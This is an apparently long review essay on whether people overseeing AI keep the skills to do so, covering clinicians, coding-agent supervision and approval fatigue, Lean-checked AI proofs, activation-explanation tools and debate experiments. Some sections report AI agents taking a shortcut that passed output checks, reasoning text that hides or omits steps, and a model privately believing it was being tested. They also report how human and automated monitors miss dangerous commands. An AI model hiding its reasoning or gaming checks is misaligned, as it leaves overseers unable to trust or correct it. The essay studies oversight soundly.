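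The survey is better evidence of how quickly clinicians' use of AI is growing. The share of doctors who use AI several times a day at work rose from 10 percent in 2025 to 38 percent in 2026. If AI weakens their skills, most of the effect has probably not had time to appear.

### Skills that stop mattering

Doctors can lose some skills without much harm. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who used to worry about younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery. They did not know how to open the abdomen, and he wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

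The skill of operating the old way became unnecessary because the new methods improved enough for surgeons to treat many of the resulting complications with them. Until then, patients needed surgeons who had the older skill. Surgeons using keyhole instruments also still do the operation themselves, whereas an overseer has to judge a machine's work, which often takes the same knowledge as doing it.

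Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people should let go of obsolete skills, such as changing a car's gears by hand, because maintaining them takes time from learning more useful ones. They see a problem when people remain accountable for a task but no longer understand it well enough to step in. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly consider skill reallocation unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve what people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

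By these standards, a fixed-asset accountant could safely forget the calculations only if the firm always had working software and someone else who could spot its errors. The firm had neither once it changed systems. Doctors who use a polyp detector also cannot safely forget how to recognise polyps.

The Polish figures don't show that the AI made up for any skill the doctors lost. Doctors there found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 percent before they had it. Where AI does more than make up for the loss, there is a good argument that patients are better off. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, summarizes that argument in the Science Media Centre's collection as "who cares if more cancer is identified", without endorsing it.

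## Field studies of people supervising AI agents

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies judged one mark at a time, and each mark pointed to something they could see on the screen. A person supervising an AI agent has much more to judge. If a programmer asks an agent to add a feature to a website, the agent reads files, runs commands and rewrites code, deciding the order as it goes. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action, because the user lets the agent decide how to do the work.

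Errors can enter when an agent interprets the goal, plans or carries out the plan, and later steps build on earlier ones. Even an agent that records everything it does can be opaque in practice, because the record can take so long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Anyone could check the answer with a map, but checking how the agents reached it would mean reading something as long as a research paper.

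People also tend to check an agent's work later than they would check advice. A doctor sees a recommendation before acting on it, but someone supervising an agent may discover a mistake only after the agent has deleted a file. Sometimes nobody checks the work at all. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

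### Auditing, watching and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests how well agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its final figures fell within the accepted range, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the team audited the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

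The figures were acceptable in this case, but the same shortcut would give wrong figures for any group in which the chosen fly was unusual. A scientist who wants to use the agent again therefore needs to know its method, which can't be inferred from correct figures. Auditing the method requires a readable record and a person who knows how the analysis should go. Passi and Singh warn that the agent's own account of its reasoning is no substitute for such an audit.

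Another task shows what someone watching an agent live would have to look for. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had already gone wrong.

This quick check requires knowledge of flies and almost none of the agent, but it misses smaller errors. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. The team also examined its agents' results afterwards instead of watching them run, so the example does not show whether anyone could watch continuously through a long run.

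Steering, or guiding the agent before it starts, required deciding how much of the method to put in the instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to choose a method, which exposed its wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions supplied intermediate steps and ready-made code, but the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones.

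Giving an agent the solution is acceptable outside a test, but the person must already know where the agent is likely to go wrong, and spelling everything out uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. Auditing, watching and steering all relied on the scientists' own knowledge of the analysis, so losing that knowledge would weaken all three. Passi and Singh did not measure whether working with agents had changed that knowledge.

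### What developers do instead of watching

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by limiting what it could do and drafting a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

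The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they often took shortcuts. Several judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on what that developer knew about the code.

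Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". This developer made the effort to check the code, but may not have known enough Go to recognise a mistake. If agents keep writing the Go code, the developer may never learn enough to recognise one.

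Developers who know a language well can still struggle with code they did not write. One spent quite some time understanding the code just to change a font size. This is a loss of familiarity with a particular program rather than of programming skill, and it resembles the problem faced by Bainbridge's operators, who had to take over without an up-to-date understanding of the process. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried that their understanding of their own code would erode.

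Twelve of the 17 developers in the interviews worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have since taken on longer tasks. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers working on their own projects and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. The observed developers distinguished waiting from monitoring. While they waited, some planned work for other agents, and one sometimes watched YouTube. In the Reddit discussions, one developer described agents running "for days without interruption", too long for anyone to watch from start to finish.

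Park and colleagues compared their observations with Sheridan's older model of how people supervise automation. In that model, supervisors finish a task by reflecting on what happened and improving their own understanding. The developers Park and colleagues observed instead updated files of instructions and project knowledge for the agent to use next time. Writing down a lesson may help a developer learn it, but the agent can use it even if the developer forgets.

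In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. None of these studies tested whether doing so is enough to protect their skills.

### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to show how supervision changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent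 starts working until it stops.

The growth in automatic approval could be due to complacency, or people may have sensibly moved from approving each action to intervening when needed. Anthropic favours the second explanation, because people who interrupt more often must be paying some attention.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of good oversight than it appears. Some of it follows from the change in approvals, since users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one and have less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Only some interruptions correct the agent. Anthropic classified 32 percent as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent as occurring when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

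The records also do not show how many mistakes users missed. In a hypothetical example, the agent goes wrong in 6 percent of new users' turns and in 18 percent of experienced users' turns, because the experienced users' tasks are harder. Even if every interruption caught a mistake, new users would catch 83 percent of mistakes and experienced users only 50 percent. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

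Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides more direct evidence. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, though this alone proves little because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

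Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved fastest. Still, the result points to complacency, and a drop within one session is too fast to be deskilling.

The same Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but they show that people do not approve everything by habit. A plan is easier to judge than a long series of separate commands, and users see it while they can still change the approach.

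Both readings can therefore be partly right. People pay too little attention to individual requests, so they give up little protection when they stop approving them one by one. Whether the change is sensible depends on what replaces those approvals. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

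Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Code review can miss risky actions, since an agent can read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code.

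Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. The developers reported their own behavior, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

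### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72 percent of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable, although 63 percent found supervision very or extremely demanding in at least half of the activities they rated. But developers also get working software out of it, so people who only review what an AI did for someone else have less to enjoy.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months following eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course. The course's 159 students discussed exercises with the assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The assistant was a chatbot, not an agent, but the researchers expect this kind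 of delayed review to become more common as agents spread.

One researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks and gave out four questionnaires. At the first workshop, the tutors described the reviewing as boring and tiring, though they had enough freedom and could manage the workload. Their biggest concern was that they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. For the first two months the comments did not change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality first. Over the term, the tutors brought up the reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings.

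In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | Intended benefit | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Variety, control and a lighter load | They could focus on more interesting conversations, but the work was still repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | It gave them a sense of community |
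| Comments on the quality of their reviews | Feeling competent | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Messages to students | Contact with students | Little contact, since students were anonymous and could not reply, but a more direct way to intervene |
| Saving conversations for later | Control and a lighter load | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| One update of the assistant based on their comments | Variety and a visible effect | Encouraging, but they wanted continuous improvement |

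The filter fits what Faas and colleagues found in their earlier grading workshops, where participants preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or for borderline cases rather than check every answer.

Only one tutor's sense of competence had grown with practice before the changes, but afterwards it rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. Some tutors, but not all, found the work more stimulating. Although the tutors liked sharing conversations, all but one rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new page made tutors notice how little contact the task had offered.

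The study made six changes at once for eight tutors and had no comparison group, so it cannot show which change helped, or whether any did. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, at a busy time of term. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it is unknown whether more motivated tutors were better overseers.

Even so, the complaints are useful evidence about opacity. Some tutors wanted to understand the AI better, but nearly all wanted to know what their own work achieved. Explaining the assistant's answers would not have told them that, or what counted as a good answer. Tutors noticed that they were judging similar behaviour in opposite ways and asked for a common standard, which the teaching team would have had to set.

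### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They cite the loss of practice that Bainbridge described and repeated requests for approval, which people stop thinking about. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training would favour confident, simplified plans, and users would scrutinise those even less.

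The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite supports parts of this argument. People rely too much on AI, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews show experienced developers taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity. This suggests the writers did less mental work at the time, but it doesn't suggest they had lost the ability to do it. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested people's unaided performance before and after a long period of supervising agents. They infer the decline from older automation and other uses of AI, and they present the training loop only as a possibility.

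The field studies are also not fully independent of this argument, because Samir Passi co-wrote the laboratory study, the interview study and Mitchell and colleagues' paper.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during the task. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

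Anthropic's experiment suggests a better objection. The testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure can't be due to supervising wearing them down. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If software is that much better at this part of oversight, people lose little by giving it up, and they can spend the time on plans and results. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the checker lets its agent work longer without stopping, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

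The objection is strongest for commands that are dangerous whatever the task. The agent that used one fly to represent the group did nothing that a security check would block, and the team caught the error only because they knew how the analysis should be done. People still need such knowledge, and supervising agents may give them less practice using it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is long enough to make any such loss worth measuring.

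## Checking AI work that people cannot follow

The biologists who caught an agent using one fly to represent a whole group knew how the analysis should be done. AI systems now also do work that no available reviewer could have done and few could follow. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may be impossible in some situations. They warn that a poorly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

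Reviewers who cannot follow an AI's work can have a program check it mechanically, rely on an explanation of how the AI reached its answer, or get help from a second AI. All of these require skill, though often a different skill from doing the work.

### Proofs that a program has checked

Mechanical checking works best in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

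About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A human reader can easily overlook a misplaced minus sign, but the checker would reject a proof that depends on one.

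The checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. People still have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they care about. Xena illustrates the problem with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake.

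A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a short statement easily, but some statements are very long. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that give this theorem its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

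The author thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that the system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. But a successful proof offers less protection against mistakes that weaken a theorem.

Sometimes the code proves a different result from the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

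Reviewers also have to run the checker themselves. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author would not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean, the checker, has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that could let it accept an invalid proof.

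According to Xena, there is no reason to think that OpenAI's results would fail these tests, but as of November nobody had applied them systematically. Google DeepMind similarly warns that although the proofs in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-written formal mathematics, are machine-checked, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to write mathematics in this form but think rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

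Checking a statement takes much less work than following a proof thousands of lines long. But mathematicians learn what definitions mean largely by using them in proofs. If they stopped working through proofs, they might eventually get worse at checking statements too, though nobody seems to have tested this. Similarly, a doctor who stops searching for polyps might get worse at judging one that an AI has marked.

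Few other kinds of work have such a checker. A program can sometimes prove that software meets a precise specification, but a caseworker cannot write down exactly what makes a decision about a family's benefits fair.

### What understanding adds to a correct proof

With a checked proof, people can be almost certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Checked proofs therefore separate verifiability from opacity more cleanly than most experiments on AI advice do. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that it appeared almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

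One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with Lean code, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help".

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture got a different reception. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot be vastly faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model and wrote it out in full in Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson said he had not yet understood the proof but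 believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Four of those experts wrote an explanation for other researchers, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). It divides the argument into four main steps, relates each to earlier work, and proves a numerically weaker version to make the main ideas easier to see. A Lean certificate gives more certainty than the paper, but a student who wanted to use the ideas on another problem would learn far more from the paper.

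Understanding also helps people see what a correct result means. After the announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on social media that the proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". Aaronson replied that it ruled out only one type of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured was impossible. He added that it did not affect the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. A proof checker could not have caught this mistake, which was about what the proof implied.

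Aaronson could correct the mistake without having followed the new argument, because he knew exactly what the theorem said and what it applied to. An overseer may therefore be able to notice when people misuse a result without following every step behind it. But Aaronson had helped pose the conjecture, and most people who rely on AI work will know much less about the question that work answers.

### What mathematicians say about their motivation

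Many mathematicians have reacted to these results with grief. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, who cried on the night of OpenAI's release and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University said he felt enormous grief but also exhilaration on some days.

Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports similar reactions from less prominent people. A postdoctoral researcher was considering leaving mathematical research. A doctoral student who had been stuck on one step of a proof saw ChatGPT solve it on the first attempt and wondered what the point of it all was.

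Opacity does not explain the student's reaction. As self-determination theory would predict, a perfectly clear solution could have been just as discouraging.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, does object to opacity. He compared several record-breaking elliptic curves, curves defined by a certain kind of equation. People had found the earlier record-holder and could explain it geometrically, but the newer ones came with only their equations. "We didn't learn anything really", he said. Many mathematicians think the purpose of a proof is to help people understand, a view they often trace to a 1994 essay by William Thurston. For them, a proof without an explanation lacks much of what made the work worth doing.

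An advisory group of senior mathematicians therefore asked AI companies to fund work on understanding the results they release. But there may be too many results for people to understand. Aaronson said he felt satisfied, awestruck and disappointed by the proof of his conjecture. He was also fatigued by the stream of solutions and wondered when anyone would have time to digest them.

Opaque results can also motivate people. Blanc and colleagues set out to explain an unfamiliar proof, though neither company involved paid them and they did not intend to publish their explanation in a journal. Xena expresses excitement about the future of the field. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) sympathises with junior mathematicians but tells senior ones, himself included, to "snap out of it" and adapt.

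These reactions came only weeks after a shock, from people who chose to speak or whom a writer on the subject sought out. They do not show how common the grief is or how long it will last. They also concern people who lost the role of finding proofs, and most overseers never had a comparable role. It is unknown whether discouraged mathematicians check AI proofs less carefully.

### Explanations of what a model was thinking

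In most other fields, a reviewer who cannot check the work mechanically has to rely on the reasons given for it. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from early 2025, summarises findings that this text often did not reflect how a model had reached its decision. Models trained to reason, such as Claude 3.7, gave more accurate accounts, but these were still not fully reliable.

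Newer models can also leave more out of their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So even if all of a model's written reasoning is true, the most important step may be missing.

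A reviewer checking a single answer may not need to know how the model reached it, as Fok and Weld argued, because a correct proof is valid even if the model guessed it. But a reviewer who will use the system again, like the biologists with their fruit flies, needs to know its real method.

Researchers have therefore tried to read explanations directly from a model's internal activity. While a model works, its state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model, $V$, to turn an activation $h$ into a description in English. A second model, $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

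$$h \;\longrightarrow\; V(h) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h} = R(V(h)).$$

Training rewards both models for making $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Nobody has to label activations by hand, and the researchers can score every description by how well the second model reconstructs $h$ from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who read only Claude's answers would have missed these cases.

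However, the method rewards descriptions that identify an activation, and an inaccurate description can do that. Someone who asks for "the man in the red coat" may find the right person even if the coat is orange. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* and compare the problem with written reasoning, where people also mistake text produced alongside a process for a report on it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the reconstruction score does not penalise false additions. If the second model recovers the same activation with or without a false detail, training does not push the first model to remove it.

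*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two results that fit this criticism. In one study, a description was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by guessing. In another, nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text directly contradicted. The descriptions therefore mix a lot of real information with errors, and an overseer cannot easily separate the two by reading.

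More training does not necessarily solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. A different training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Under the standard method, an overseer who found the descriptions useful could become more willing to believe false details as they became more common.

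For now, auditors can best use such descriptions as leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed what they found in Claude with independent methods. This requires turning a description into a hypothesis and designing another test for it, a specialist skill that a caseworker or nurse is unlikely to have. The researchers also found that descriptions helped AI agents in a benchmark of auditing tasks, but this does not show how much descriptions would help people.

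Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and towards research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Organisations that deploy opaque systems today should therefore not count on having a complete and accurate explanation of them soon.

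### Help from a second AI

A reviewer can also ask an AI for help judging the work. When Moshkovitz was judging the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, she asked GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, and it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. Blanc and colleagues also used Anthropic's public models while working out their explanation. All of them were experts with a good chance of noticing if the AI's help was wrong.

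Debate experiments test how well people can judge answers from AI models that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a long text that only the models could read. Human judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question and the possible answers.

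The improvement could come from hearing any informed argument rather than from hearing two sides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with questioning a single expert, mostly with people acting as the experts. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after questioning one expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

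A single expert arguing for one answer is like an AI that writes a persuasive paragraph supporting its own recommendation. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out a weak step in the argument, so the judge does not have to find it alone. This may be why debate helped in these experiments, while written rationales made evaluators worse at rejecting bad recommendations in Lane and colleagues' study.

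However, the judges in both experiments lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the text, and the debaters could quote passages from it as evidence. A judge who does not know the mathematics might read every line of a disputed proof and still not be able to tell which side is right. Debate should help most when the experts can reduce their disagreement to something the judge can check, such as whether one of them has described a passage accurately. It should help least when both sides make the same mistake, because neither will point it out.

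The experiments also measured people's accuracy only while they had help. Judges might learn from hearing an answer criticised, as people did from contrastive explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, or they might come to rely on the opponent to find every fault.

When people cannot judge an individual output even with help, they can still monitor how a system performs over many tasks, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. A hospital could compare an AI's diagnoses with what doctors later find, even if no one understands how the AI reached them. But this catches mistakes only after they happen, and someone must eventually find the right answer without relying on the AI.

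## Practice rules, tests and designs meant to keep overseers capable

An employer that needs people who can find the right answer without an AI can make them practise, test their unaided skill, or design their work so that they keep thinking. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and airport security already require versions of all three. Their rules address lost practice and wandering attention, whatever the cause, but barely address opacity.

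### Minimum amounts of practice

A practice floor is the minimum practice a person must have to keep doing a job, and it is meant to prevent deskilling. US federal regulations set such floors for airline pilots (*Pilot qualification*) and nuclear reactor operators (*Licenses*), both in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The table also covers the rules for US airport screeners, as described in *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

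| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators | Airport screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice needed to stay active | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | No gap in screening of 15 days or more |
| Return after falling short | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours on shift under supervision, with a full tour of the plant | Retraining that depends on the length of the absence |
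| Regular tests | Takeoffs, landings and abnormal events, with some automation allowed | Operating test every year, and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years | Annual test, plus covert tests |

The pilots' rule requires three landings, but it doesn't specify how much of the approach the pilot must fly by hand, and all three may be done in a simulator. This minimum is low compared with what pilots seem to need. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had landed more than three times as often as the American minimum requires, yet about a quarter of them strayed beyond the licensing limits. Landings also don't give pilots practice in navigating without the flight computer, a skill the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had largely forgotten.

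The reactor rule fits Bainbridge's argument better because it requires operators to rehearse rare events. They must practise a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system every two years, if the plant's design makes these events possible. They can do this in a simulator that reproduces their plant. The shifts alone would not be enough, because operators encounter few faults in 56 or 60 quiet hours of monitoring a quarter.

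Recent practice predicts how accurately pilots fly, which supports requiring a minimum amount of practice. The evidence for any particular minimum is weaker, because none of the simulator studies compared pilots under different minimums.

Requiring a minimum level of skill can also add costs and take up staff time. In Gan and Gan's model, one such rule requires an organisation to always be able to detect half of all errors without its checker. This adds about 15 percent to the organisation's costs with the best checker, but nothing with the two weaker ones, because it would keep that much skill anyway. Staff at eight of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they sometimes found it difficult to run the checkpoints and complete the required training with the people they had.

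### The FAA's request for more manual flying

Recommending practice is easier than requiring a minimum amount, but a recommendation is also easier to ignore. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, responded to a rise in manual handling errors. It encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, for example when the workload was low.

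Three years later, auditors at the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand any more than before, and had no method for finding out. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this estimate. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

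Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its senior managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew.

Pilots could also pass their tests without showing much skill at flying by hand. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most examinees switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded.

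The auditors found even less attention to monitoring, which is most of an overseer's job. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans mentioned it. FAA inspectors said the only way they knew to assess it was to listen for pilots to call out changes. The auditors suggested measuring whether pilots notice changes in the autopilot's settings, but the FAA declined to base training on such metrics.

Part of the request became compulsory in 2019, when a rule began requiring airlines to train pilots to fly arrivals and departures manually and to handle unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that preceded the loss of Air France 447. But for everyday flights, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) only recommends practices.

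*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European aviation regulator EASA, reports that some airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends manual practice but wants airlines to assess carefully when it is safe, because practice on a real flight carries some risk for the passengers.

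Monitoring can also discourage the practice it is supposed to protect. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, in which 30 percent admitted knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents said pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the airline's flight-data system will flag them for imprecision. Less experienced pilots practise least. The survey is small and came from a training consultancy, but the incentive it describes is plausible. A software firm that ranked its reviewers by speed would give them the same reason to avoid working without AI.

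### Planted threats at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners look for bombs, guns and knives that almost never appear, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software had planted one. This method targets poor monitoring more than lost skill. It makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they rarely get from real ones.

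Threat image projection also measures each screener during normal work. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

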